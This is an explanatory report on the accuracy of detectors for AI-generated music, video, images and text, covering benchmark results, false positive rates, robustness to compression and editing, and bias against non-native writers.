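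A platform could instead require all its tests to agree before it labels a track AI-generated, as the broadcast study did with its five detectors. The overall false positive rate then can't exceed the lowest rate among the individual tests, but an AI-generated track gets through if any one test misses it. This works best when every test covers the same generators. A classifier trained only on Suno may not recognise a song from Udio, so requiring it to agree could let many Udio songs through.

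## Laboratory tests of music detectors

Researchers measure a detector's recall and false positive rate by running it on tracks whose origin they know. The best detectors make almost no mistakes on clean files from familiar sources. But some miss more than 90% of AI-generated tracks when the generator is new or someone has altered the audio, and most wrongly flag a large share of human music from unfamiliar sources. How often a detector makes these errors depends largely on what it measures.

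### How upsampling leaves peaks in the spectrum

A music generator usually works on a compressed version of a song, with far fewer values per second than finished audio. Its last part, the decoder, expands this version into a waveform through a series of upsampling layers. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer showed mathematically that a common type of upsampling layer, the transposed convolution, leaves regular peaks in the spectrum.

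A layer with a stride of k multiplies the number of values by k. It inserts k − 1 zeros after each value and then smooths the result with a short filter. With a stride of 4, inserting the zeros turns a steady signal of 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. This is a regular pulse, which contains tones at its repetition rate and at multiples of that rate.

More generally, inserting zeros copies the signal's whole spectrum at regular intervals. If the signal had f values per second before the layer, copies of its steady component (the part at 0 Hz) appear at

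0, f, 2f, … up to ⌊k/2⌋ × f

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 1,000 values per second and a stride of 8, there are five peaks, at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. The steady component is usually strong, because layers in a neural network often add constants to their values or set negative values to zero.

The smoothing filter could in principle remove the peaks. A filter of k equal values, for example, would fill each gap with the value before it and cancel every peak except the one at 0 Hz. A trained filter is unlikely to take exactly this form. It typically has only three, five or seven values, so it can raise or lower broad regions of the spectrum but cannot cut out many narrow peaks.

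Each further layer copies the peaks from the layers before it. If P is the product of all the strides, the finished audio can contain ⌊P/2⌋ + 1 peaks. EnCodec, a program that compresses audio and rebuilds it with a decoder of this kind, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Their product is 320, so its audio can contain 161 peaks. At 48,000 samples per second, the peaks are 150 Hz apart.

The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, not on the training music. Pons, Pascual and colleagues had already shown in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) that the artefacts are present before a network is trained. Afchar and colleagues trained another audio codec, DAC, four times, using three music collections and two random starting points for one of them. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, and only their heights varied. More or better training music will therefore not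 remove the peaks, but redesigning the decoder could. Some other upsampling methods leave a dip in the spectrum instead of peaks.

### A classifier built on the peaks

Deezer's researchers turned this finding into a simple classifier. It averages the spectrum over the whole track. Because the notes keep changing, the melody blurs into a smooth slope, while the artefacts stay at the same frequencies and stand out. The classifier then subtracts the slope and keeps the range from 5 to 16 kHz, which contains little of the melody. Finally, a logistic regression multiplies the height of the spectrum at each frequency by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

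In the researchers' own test, this method correctly classified 99.97% of human-made tracks. It detected every track from the Suno and Udio versions they had trained it on, and at least 99.9% of tracks from two older Suno versions that were not in its training data. But it detected only 39.8% of tracks from a Udio version that was not in its training data. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio had changed its decoder between the two versions.

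SpecTTTra, a much larger neural classifier, detected 96% of tracks from the same Udio version in its developers' test. This suggests the tracks contained other traces that the simple method did not measure.

### Classifiers that learn from spectrograms

SpecTTTra learns from spectrograms, which are images that show how loud each frequency is at each moment. Researchers train the network on thousands of labelled examples, and it finds patterns that separate AI-generated music from human music. It can detect traces that nobody has described, but it can also learn accidental differences between the two sets of files.

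Du and colleagues found that in one widely used collection, all the AI-generated clips were 10 seconds long, while the human tracks were longer. A version of SpecTTTra trained on these files wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the human tracks as AI-generated. When the researchers cut the same tracks to 10 seconds and filled the remaining time with silence, it flagged all of them.

Other cues relate more to how generators make music. Liu and colleagues found that the network ResNet18+Spec focused on frequencies between 5 and 8 kHz in songs with vocals. This range includes the hiss of "s" and "sh", which generators often exaggerate. The researchers also found errors that a musician could recognise, such as guitar notes beyond the end of the fretboard and piano passages with more than ten notes at once. They suggest that future detectors could use these errors.

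### MUSEBENCH

MUSEBENCH, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests both kinds of classifier on the same music. It has 361,166 tracks with a total length of 5,296 hours:

- 19,903 human-made tracks from YouTube and Jamendo, a site for independent musicians
- 179,224 AI-generated tracks from ten generators, including Suno, Udio and Google DeepMind's Lyria RealTime
- 143,480 altered copies of AI-generated tracks
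- 9,887 human-made tracks that a generator had remixed
- 8,672 human-made tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010

For eight of the generators, the researchers used an AI model to describe the human-made tracks and gave the descriptions to the generators as prompts. This kept the styles similar, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising genres. The researchers took the Suno and Udio songs from an existing collection.

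The benchmark compares 11 detectors. Liu and colleagues trained nine of them on 70% of the human-made and AI-generated tracks, then tested them on other tracks from the same sources. The remaining two, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, are commercial services. Each detector received a random 10-second excerpt of each track.

In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of human-made tracks that the detector did not flag. The Free Music Archive figures are calculated from the published accuracy.

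| Detector | What it analyses | Balanced accuracy, main test | Human tracks flagged, main test | Human tracks flagged, Free Music Archive | AI tracks missed after pitch and tempo changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | Spectrogram | 100.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 11.3% |
| AST | Spectrogram | 100.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 4.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 99.8% | 0.2% | 56.5% | 17.0% |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 99.7% | 0.3% | 59.3% | 19.9% |
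| SpecTTTra | Spectrogram | 99.5% | 0.6% | 60.3% | 16.7% |
| Deezer's published method | Spectral peaks | 97.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 93.6% |
| M5 | Waveform | 94.3% | 9.9% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform | 82.3% | 31.6% | 60.4% | 5.3% |
| Q-SVM | Simple audio statistics | 68.9% | 27.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% |
| Ircam Amplify | Not public | 81.0% | 9.0% | Not tested | 42.1% |
| Resemble AI | Not public | 46.9% | 70.8% | Not tested | 29.8% |

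All five spectrogram networks scored above 99% in the main test. On the Free Music Archive tracks, six of the nine trained detectors were right less than 60% of the time. ResNet18+Spec, which had made almost no errors in the main test, flagged 72% of the human music as AI-generated. These flags were certainly wrong, because the recordings are older than any of the generators.

The networks had probably learned to recognise the particular YouTube and Jamendo files used as examples of human music in training, so they classified other human recordings as AI-generated. A near-perfect benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of how often a network would wrongly flag musicians on a streaming service.

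Deezer's published method was less accurate in the main test, but it wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the Free Music Archive tracks. One likely reason is that it looks for peaks at specific frequencies, which human recordings are unlikely to contain whatever their source. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may also be biased towards labelling tracks as human, since it missed most tracks from several generators when they trained it without music from those generators.

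Deezer's method made fewer errors with longer excerpts. With 30 seconds of audio, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of human tracks in the main test instead of 2.0%, and missed 1.2% of AI-generated tracks instead of 2.8%. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers left out two generators whose clips are too short. A streaming service has the whole song, so it could use even longer excerpts.

The nine trained detectors need little computing time. The slowest, AST, took 4.25 milliseconds per track on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that speed, one processor could score a 10-second excerpt from each of Tidal's roughly 190,000 daily deliveries in less than 15 minutes, not counting the time to load and prepare the files.

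MUSEBENCH did not test the detector that Deezer runs on its service. On *AI-Music Detection*, the web page for their code, Afchar and colleagues describe the published method as a component that led to that detector. Deezer's detector may therefore have other parts, and its error rates could be higher or lower than the published method's.

### Ircam Amplify's claimed and measured error rates

Liu and colleagues gave Ircam Amplify's detector 1,990 human-made tracks, and it flagged 9.0% of them, or about 179. At the company's claimed false-positive rate of below 0.02%, it should have flagged fewer than one.

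The lower estimate of the false-positive rate, 2.3%, is too low for this test. It assumes that the published precision of 98.6% describes this sample, which also included 4,500 AI-generated tracks. The precision matches a false-positive rate of 9.0% if the researchers calculated it for the full benchmark, where AI-generated tracks outnumber human-made ones nine to one. The balanced accuracy of 81.0% also matches 9.0%. At that rate, precision would be about 89% if AI-generated and human-made tracks were equally common.

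Tidal's own system probably makes fewer mistakes than this, as its catalogue figures suggest. Liu and colleagues gave the detector only 10 seconds of each track and counted any score above 0.5 as a flag, while a service can set a stricter threshold. Some of the 179 flags may also have been correct. About half of the benchmark's human music came from Jamendo, and when Du and colleagues built their own collection from that site, they excluded accounts that appeared to upload AI-generated music. But a few mislabelled tracks are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.02% and 9.0%.

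Recall averaged 71.1% but varied widely between generators. Ircam Amplify missed none of the 250 Suno tracks, but it missed 30% of the 250 Udio tracks, 79% of the Lyria RealTime tracks and 93% of the Riffusion tracks. The perfect score on Suno may not hold for current music, because the tracks came from versions 2 to 3.5 and other researchers were testing detectors on version 5 in 2026.

### Altered tracks

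Changing a song's speed shifts every frequency in it, including those of the artefact peaks. Deezer's published method looks for peaks at fixed frequencies, which explains why it missed 93.6% of AI-generated tracks in MUSEBENCH after pitch and tempo changes.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, whose authors include two Deezer researchers, describes a solution. Playing a song at α times its normal speed multiplies each frequency f by α, and

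log(α × f) = log f + log α

Changing a track's speed shifts every peak by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. The new detector slides a learned template along this scale and uses the best match as its score. The position of that match also shows how much someone has changed the speed.

The researchers tested both methods on songs from Suno v5. The recall figures here are calculated from the reported precision and F1 scores. When both methods were trained only on unaltered tracks, the original caught about 0.4% of speed-changed songs and the new one about 58%. Adding speed-changed songs to the training data raised the new method's recall to about 98%, but it still caught only about 16% of songs whose pitch had been changed separately from their speed. Its scores for those songs were still well separated from its scores for human music (AUROC 0.963), so a lower threshold could catch many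 of them.

Most of the neural networks in MUSEBENCH coped better with altered tracks, but each had weaknesses. AST missed only 4.2% of AI-generated tracks after pitch and tempo changes but 24.9% after MP3 compression. The other four spectrogram networks missed less than 1% of the compressed tracks. When the researchers added noise designed to fool the two waveform networks, those two missed about 90% of AI-generated tracks, while the spectrogram networks missed between 9% and 12%.

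Ircam Amplify missed 63.6% of AI-generated tracks after MP3 compression and 41.9% after their loudness was adjusted to a standard level, compared with 28.9% in the main test. Both are routine steps in music production, so detection can fail even when nobody is trying to avoid it. Each of these results comes from only 300 tracks.

*The AI music arms race* (2025), an earlier study by Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues, also found that commercial detectors were sensitive to such changes. Its dataset contained 20,000 AI-generated and 10,000 human-made songs. According to the summary in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, changing only the sampling rate reversed the classification of a large share of the AI-generated songs. This affected all the detectors tested, including Ircam Amplify's.

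### New generators

To estimate how a detector would perform on a new generator, researchers train it without one generator's tracks and then test it on those tracks. In MUSEBENCH, ResNet18+Spec missed at most 0.9% of the tracks from any left-out generator, while SpecTTTra missed 52% of Riffusion's. Deezer's published method missed from 0.3% to 97%, depending on the generator.

These results may make the networks look better than they are. SpecTTTra missed only 0.8% of Suno tracks when Liu and colleagues left Suno out of its training, but the Suno and Udio songs came from the same earlier collection, so a network trained on the Udio songs could also have learned how that collection stored its files.

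Du and colleagues standardised the length, loudness and sampling rate of all their audio. SpecTTTra still missed about 65% of tracks from a Suno model left out of its training, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of human music. The test also used newer versions of Suno and only instrumental tracks, so file handling may explain only part of the difference.

An update to a familiar generator can cause the same problem. SpecTTTra, trained on Suno v3.5, caught almost all songs from that version but only about 23% of those from Suno v5, according to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, detectors trained on Suno v3.5 showed a similar pattern on released tracks by the artists with the most AI flags. The detectors' scores rose after that version came out in 2024 and later fell, probably because artists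 had moved to newer versions.

IncrementDET has a separate test for each generator, so it can learn to detect a new generator by adding a test, which Du and colleagues call enrolment. An existing music model, which never changes, turns each track into a list of 2,048 numbers. The new test is a small classifier that learns from these numbers to separate the new generator's tracks from a fixed set of human ones.

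In tests with thresholds meant to flag 5% of human music, IncrementDET caught an average of 68% of tracks from a generator it had not enrolled. After enrolment with 25 tracks, this rose to 93%, and its recall on the other 11 generators stayed at 99%. SpecTTTra reached 85% after further training on the same 25 tracks, but its recall on the other generators dropped from 95% to 43%. Enrolment with 300 tracks took only 9 to 14 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

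Suno was the hardest generator to enrol. IncrementDET caught 25.5% of its tracks before enrolment and 57% after enrolment with 25 tracks. For ten of the other 11 generators, it caught at least 97.5% after enrolment. Because Suno accounts for most of the AI-generated music that Tidal identifies, the average overstates how much a streaming service would gain from such a quick update. Du and colleagues also used only instrumental music, although Suno produces songs with vocals by default.

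A platform can enrol a generator only if it knows the generator exists and can get examples of its music. For a public service such as Suno, the platform could create the examples itself. A private generator would be harder to enrol, but tracks from a similar one could help, because detection was usually best when the detector had already learned a generator with the same basic design.

### Edited human recordings

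People often upload sped-up, slowed-down or remixed versions of human recordings, and this editing can leave traces that resemble those of a generator. In *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026), Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues trained a spectrogram network to tell AI-generated music from edited recordings. They collected 311 AI-generated and 311 edited versions of 95 songs from YouTube, and tested the network on versions of songs that they had kept out of training.

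The network misclassified 28% of the 10-second clips of edited music as AI-generated and missed 16% of the AI-generated clips. When it combined the clips from each video, its balanced accuracy was 81%. The test included only about 100 videos, so that 81% is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points in either direction.

This network's 28% false positive rate is not a reliable estimate for other detectors. It was trained on only about 420 videos, and a larger training set might reduce its errors. The labels were also uncertain, because an uploader may have used AI tools to make a version that the researchers labelled as edited. However, the network's training data included edited music, whereas many detectors are trained on original human recordings and may make more errors on edited music.

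### Songs with human and AI-generated parts

Most detectors classify a song as either AI-generated or human-made. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) tested how Deezer's published method classifies songs with both AI-generated and human-made parts. They took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. To simulate an AI-generated part, they passed one of these recordings through EnCodec, which adds the decoder's artefacts but keeps the original performance.

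The method made no mistakes on songs in which both parts were human or both were simulated AI. But it flagged 55% of songs with AI vocals and human accompaniment as fully AI-generated, and 99% of those with human vocals and AI accompaniment. The difference probably comes from percussion, which is strong in the frequency range where the method looks for peaks. The method also flagged more songs when the AI vocals were louder, from 12% with quiet vocals to 89% with loud ones.

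Separating the vocals from the accompaniment before running the detector did not solve the problem. When only the accompaniment was AI-generated, the detector still classified the human vocals as AI-generated in 94.7% of songs, apparently because the separation software spread the artefacts to both parts. Rigaud and colleagues then built a classifier that combines the detector's score for the whole mix with the relative loudness of each part. This reduced the error rate to 26.2%, which is still high for singers whose voices the system might mislabel.

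Another approach is to estimate how much of a song is AI-generated. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, define this share by the energy of the sound:

α = energy of the AI-generated parts / energy of all parts

Researchers made 21,212 mixes from 240 songs, using EnCodec to simulate the AI-generated parts. An ordinary detector, which classifies songs as AI-generated or not, typically gave a score near 0.05 until AI-generated parts supplied about half of a mix's energy. When they supplied more than 90%, the typical score was about 0.97. A score of 0.5 from such a detector therefore doesn't mean that half of the song is AI-generated. The detector identified AI-generated drums and guitar much more easily than AI-generated vocals or bass.

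A network trained to estimate α directly was wrong by 7.6 percentage points on average. Both this study and the one by Rigaud and colleagues used a single codec and simple mixes, so neither shows how well these methods would work on parts made with Suno and mixed by a producer.

Even an accurate estimate of α may not be enough for a platform, because a generated lead vocal can define a song while supplying little of its energy. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. MUSEBENCH counts it as an error when a detector fails to flag a human song that a generator has remixed, and by this measure Ircam Amplify missed 39.6% of such tracks. Some of those misses could be correct decisions for a service that acts only on fully AI-generated music.

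### Broadcast audio

Television makes detection harder because music is often short, quiet and covered by speech. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* collected 40 hours of clips, about half with AI-generated music and half with human-made music, from an archive that covers more than 4,200 channels. It tested two versions of the same spectrogram network, one trained on clean music and the other on a mixture of clean music and music with speech added.

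| Test audio | F1, clean training | F1, training with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean music | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Artificial mixes of music and other broadcast sounds | 0.342 | 0.661 |
| Real television | 0.186 | 0.472 |

Part of the decline on the artificial mixes comes from the threshold. The clean-trained network still had an AUROC of 0.909 on these mixes, so it usually gave AI-generated music a higher score than human music, and a different threshold would have produced fewer errors. On real television, its AUROC was only 0.707, so any threshold would either miss many AI-generated tracks or wrongly flag many human ones. Training with speech raised the AUROC only to 0.775.

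The test probably understates how hard it is to find AI-generated music on television. A song counted as AI-generated only if five detectors, including the clean-trained network, all identified it as such from a clean copy. The test therefore left out AI-generated songs that were hard to detect even without speech, and the network had recognised the clean version of every AI-generated song it missed on television.

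## Laboratory tests of video, image and text detectors

Like music detectors, detectors for video, images and text do worse on new generators and altered files, but how much worse varies widely. Given a few hundred words, the best commercial text detectors catch almost all AI writing produced with plain prompts and hardly ever flag human writing. Published video detectors miss most clips from the newest generators at any false positive rate a platform could accept. Image detectors perform better than video detectors but worse than text detectors.

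### What video detectors measure

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested video detectors that examine frames one at a time and others that compare frames. WaveRep checks each frame for faint, fine-grained patterns that a generator leaves when it enlarges an image or removes noise from it. These patterns are the visual counterpart of the spectral peaks in AI-generated music. Other detectors run each frame through a large pretrained image network, then apply a small classifier trained on that network's output.

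Temporal detectors check for unnatural changes between video frames. One of them, D3, converts each frame into a list of numbers and measures how quickly the change between frames speeds up or slows down. Detectors such as Skyra-RL use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures or video and produces text, to judge whether the scene looks plausible.

### The newest video generators

Detectors do best on output from the generator they were trained on. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 33 detectors on more than 440,000 videos from 31 generators, training them on Open-Sora videos by default. The video network X3D had an AUROC of 1.00 on Open-Sora videos but only 0.64 on videos from Wan 2.1. The study did not include videos from Google's Veo 3 or OpenAI's Sora 2.

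*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published detectors on videos from newer generators. The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, then gave each clip's first frame and a description of the clip to nine generators. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the real clips. Flagging clips at random at that rate would catch 5% of the AI-generated ones. The table shows the results for the five commercial generators.

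| Generator | Average recall of the seven detectors | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse | 6.4% | 18.7% |
| Hailuo | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Kling | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Runway | 2.8% | 8.0% |

The seven detectors did no better than chance on average, although they had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier benchmarks. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better when the researchers asked it whether each clip was real. Its balanced accuracy was 63% overall and 54% on Seedance 2.0 clips. Human reviewers recognised only 41% of those clips as AI-generated.

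All seven detectors are research software, and some are several years old. A platform that trains its own detector on the output of current generators could do better.

*ExposeAnyone* (2026) found that face-forgery and image detectors also failed on videos from Sora 2. Its own method, which models how a particular person's expressions follow their speech, reached an AUROC of 0.944. A platform could use this method to protect a politician or singer if it has genuine footage of them, but not to check clips of people for whom it has none.

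### What re-posting does to a video

Apps compress the videos people upload, mostly by discarding fine detail that viewers don't notice. WaveRep relies on the same detail. To measure how much this compression impairs detection, Liu, Luan and colleagues studied how six apps, including TikTok, Instagram and WhatsApp, compress real uploads. They then simulated one to 20 rounds of this compression on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited.

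At a false positive rate of 1%, WaveRep caught 14.1% of the AI videos and Skyra-RL caught 11.4%. None of the other 16 detectors caught more than 4%. The researchers also ran some detectors on their own videos before compression and on Ma, Xue and colleagues' benchmark. These tests separate the effect of new material from that of re-posting. The figures below are AUROCs.

| Detector | Earlier benchmark | New videos, before compression | New videos, after five rounds |
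|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | About 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | About 0.57 |
| D3 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |

WaveRep worked well on videos from new generators but lost nearly all its signal when videos were compressed. It still detected some videos in the main test, probably because 40 percent of the test videos had been compressed only once.

Re-posting hardly affected D3, but it was never accurate enough to use. At its default threshold, it flagged 44% of real videos as AI-generated. Its false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on videos with common camera effects, such as an autofocus that keeps searching, than on videos without them.

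Vision-language models can also miss more AI-generated videos after the videos are shared on social media. Liang, Ma and colleagues simulated this sharing and tested models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect AI-generated video. The models' average recall fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

Milder compression interferes less with detection. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), a new detector could still find useful evidence in videos compressed once at ordinary settings, though the videos came from older generators such as Veo 2. A platform can therefore improve detection by scanning each file before compressing it, but it can't restore evidence that another app has already discarded.

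### Images

Image detectors look for similar traces, such as regularities between neighbouring pixels or noise unlike a camera's. Some run the image through part of a generator and measure how closely the output matches the original, because generators usually reproduce AI-generated images more closely than photographs. Detectors that rely on fine detail are again vulnerable to compression. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-containing images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and found that JPEG compression reduced the best detector's performance more than blurring or lower resolution did.

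File formats can distort these results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC rose by 0.022 after heavy JPEG compression, as if compression made AI-generated images easier to detect. But the real and AI-generated images were originally in different formats. When the researchers saved them all in the same way before compressing them, the rise shrank to 0.011.

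*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on images from the web: 600 that creators, journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated or AI-edited, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table shows six detectors with low false positive rates.

| Detector | Type | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Image classifier | 22.8% | 1.7% |
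| B-Free | Image classifier | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| Veritas++ | Vision-language model trained for detection | 35.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose model | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% |

PE-518 had averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 61% on this one. All ten image classifiers did worse than their earlier averages.

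Compression is unlikely to be the main reason. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduced a collection of 10,000 images from four social platforms, which had presumably compressed them too. The classifier OmniAID scored 95.7% on that collection but only 62.5% on WildAIGC-Bench. The AI images in the earlier collection came from accounts that openly share synthetic work. Many of the images in WildAIGC-Bench had circulated as evidence for false claims, and some were real photographs with one part altered. Yu and colleagues also had the original photograph for 20 of these edits, and in 17 of those pairs most detectors classified both versions as real.

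Part of the general-purpose models' lead may come from information outside the picture itself. They can recognise a fake that the news has already exposed, read a visible watermark or detect that a caption describes an event that never happened. When the researchers cropped 126 images to remove surrounding text and borders, Gemini's recall on them fell from 78% to 60%, while most image classifiers improved. These models would probably have more trouble with fakes that nobody has reported on yet.

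Other recent work is more encouraging about compression. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) presents a method that kept a mean AUROC of about 0.96 after both real and AI-generated images had gone through three rounds of re-posting. But if its scores for real and AI-generated images follow normal distributions with equal spread, the method would catch only about 56% of AI-generated images at a false positive rate of 1%, and 27% at 0.1%.

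### How text detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and choosing among the likelier ones. A detector can run a finished text through a similar model and measure how predictable its words are. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to word i given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity suggests AI writing, but formulaic human prose also has low perplexity. Binoculars, an open detector, reduces this problem by comparing perplexity across two models.

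Trained classifiers learn the style of AI writing from labelled examples. The commercial detector Pangram works this way, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within the text.

### Commercial text detectors

Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022, and AI passages generated by three recent models. Half of the AI passages came from a basic prompt. For the other half, the model read five passages by a real author and then imitated their style.

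| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, basic prompt | AI passages missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

Scientific writing was the hardest genre. Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, though the test included only 33 such passages.

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a larger test of an earlier version of Pangram, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. At a threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of them, so its false positive rate was probably below about 0.15%.

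Detectors that do well in tests can still disagree on real articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and ran them through GPTZero, which classified 108 as human-written. Nobody knows how the journalists wrote these articles, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was wrong.

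A platform must also decide which labels count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can return "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on college admissions essays when only the "AI" label counted as a flag. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted.

### Why short text is the hardest case

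Each word adds only a little evidence, so a short comment may not contain enough. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the effect for detectors that average a score over n tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Random variation in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A threshold that suits long passages therefore flags too many short ones. If it gives a chosen false positive rate at n₀ tokens, its rate at n tokens is

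1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where z is 2.33 for a chosen rate of 1%. A threshold that flags 1% of human passages with 200 tokens would flag 12% of those with 50 tokens and 30% of those with 10.

The formula assumes that human writing has the same average score at every length, which is true for Binoculars. When Janga and Zhan set Binoculars' threshold for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, it flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. A simpler detector based on word probabilities flagged 1% of them, because it scored short human passages as less predictable than long ones.

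Setting a separate threshold for each text length keeps the false positive rate constant, but short texts still contain less evidence. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of AI-generated passages with 200 tokens, 22% with 50 and 11% with 10. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found Binoculars stable across the lengths it tested, but the recall of another open detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words. A third, RADAR, flagged 61% of human texts of that length.

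Commercial detectors do better. Jabarian and Imas also separately tested passages of fewer than 50 words, using a lower threshold for Pangram. Pangram missed less than 1% of AI-generated product reviews and wrongly flagged 1.9% of human ones. It had no false positives on novel excerpts averaging nearly 1,000 words. The sample of short passages was small, with about 160 human passages across all genres, and the AI text came from models current in mid-2025.

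Total variation distance, a measure of how much human and machine output differ, also limits the accuracy of any detector. This distance is small for short comments. A person and a language model can both write "Great product, arrived on time", and a detector has only those five words to examine. An image or video contains far more data in which a generator can leave traces.

### Edited and machine-paraphrased text

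*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) uses 642 published research abstracts to compare AI-assisted writing with fully AI-generated text. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from those articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%.

The researchers also asked Gemini to improve the wording of the original abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of these versions and GPTZero 38%, although people had done the research and written the first draft. The prompt asked for rewriting, so the results don't apply to a simple grammar check. But a platform that wants to demote only fully AI-generated text can't tell from a flag whether AI wrote the text or only reworded it.

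Humanizers are tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. After Karr and colleagues applied the humanizer Undetectable AI, the two detectors flagged at most 4% of the AI-written or AI-refined abstracts. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had used a different humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Pangram's resistance to one humanizer is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

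Simple edits can also make open detectors miss most AI-generated text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced Binoculars' recall from 74% to 30% at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Non-native writers

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors misjudged had unusually low perplexity, probably because the writers used a narrower range of words. The experiment is a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

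Some detectors still mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI-generated text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT was released. The false positive rate was 100% for a detector based on word rankings, 93% for one based on the language model RoBERTa, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT and close to 0% for Binoculars. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers.

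The study compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The corrections raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but cut the rate for another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Writing more like a native speaker therefore doesn't reliably protect an author from being falsely flagged. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't measure whether detectors falsely flag non-native speakers more often.

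The pattern also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result.

There is less evidence on how commercial detectors treat non-native writers. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is the company's own finding, and many social media posts and reviews are shorter than 300 words. Epoch AI, Jabarian and Imas, and Karr and colleagues did not report separate results for non-native writers. The low average error rates they reported could hide a higher rate for this group.

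### Which media a platform can classify reliably

The next table applies Bayes' rule to some of these results, assuming that 10% of items are AI-generated.

| Material | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-posted videos | WaveRep | 14% | 1% | 61% |
| Images that circulated online | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 81% |
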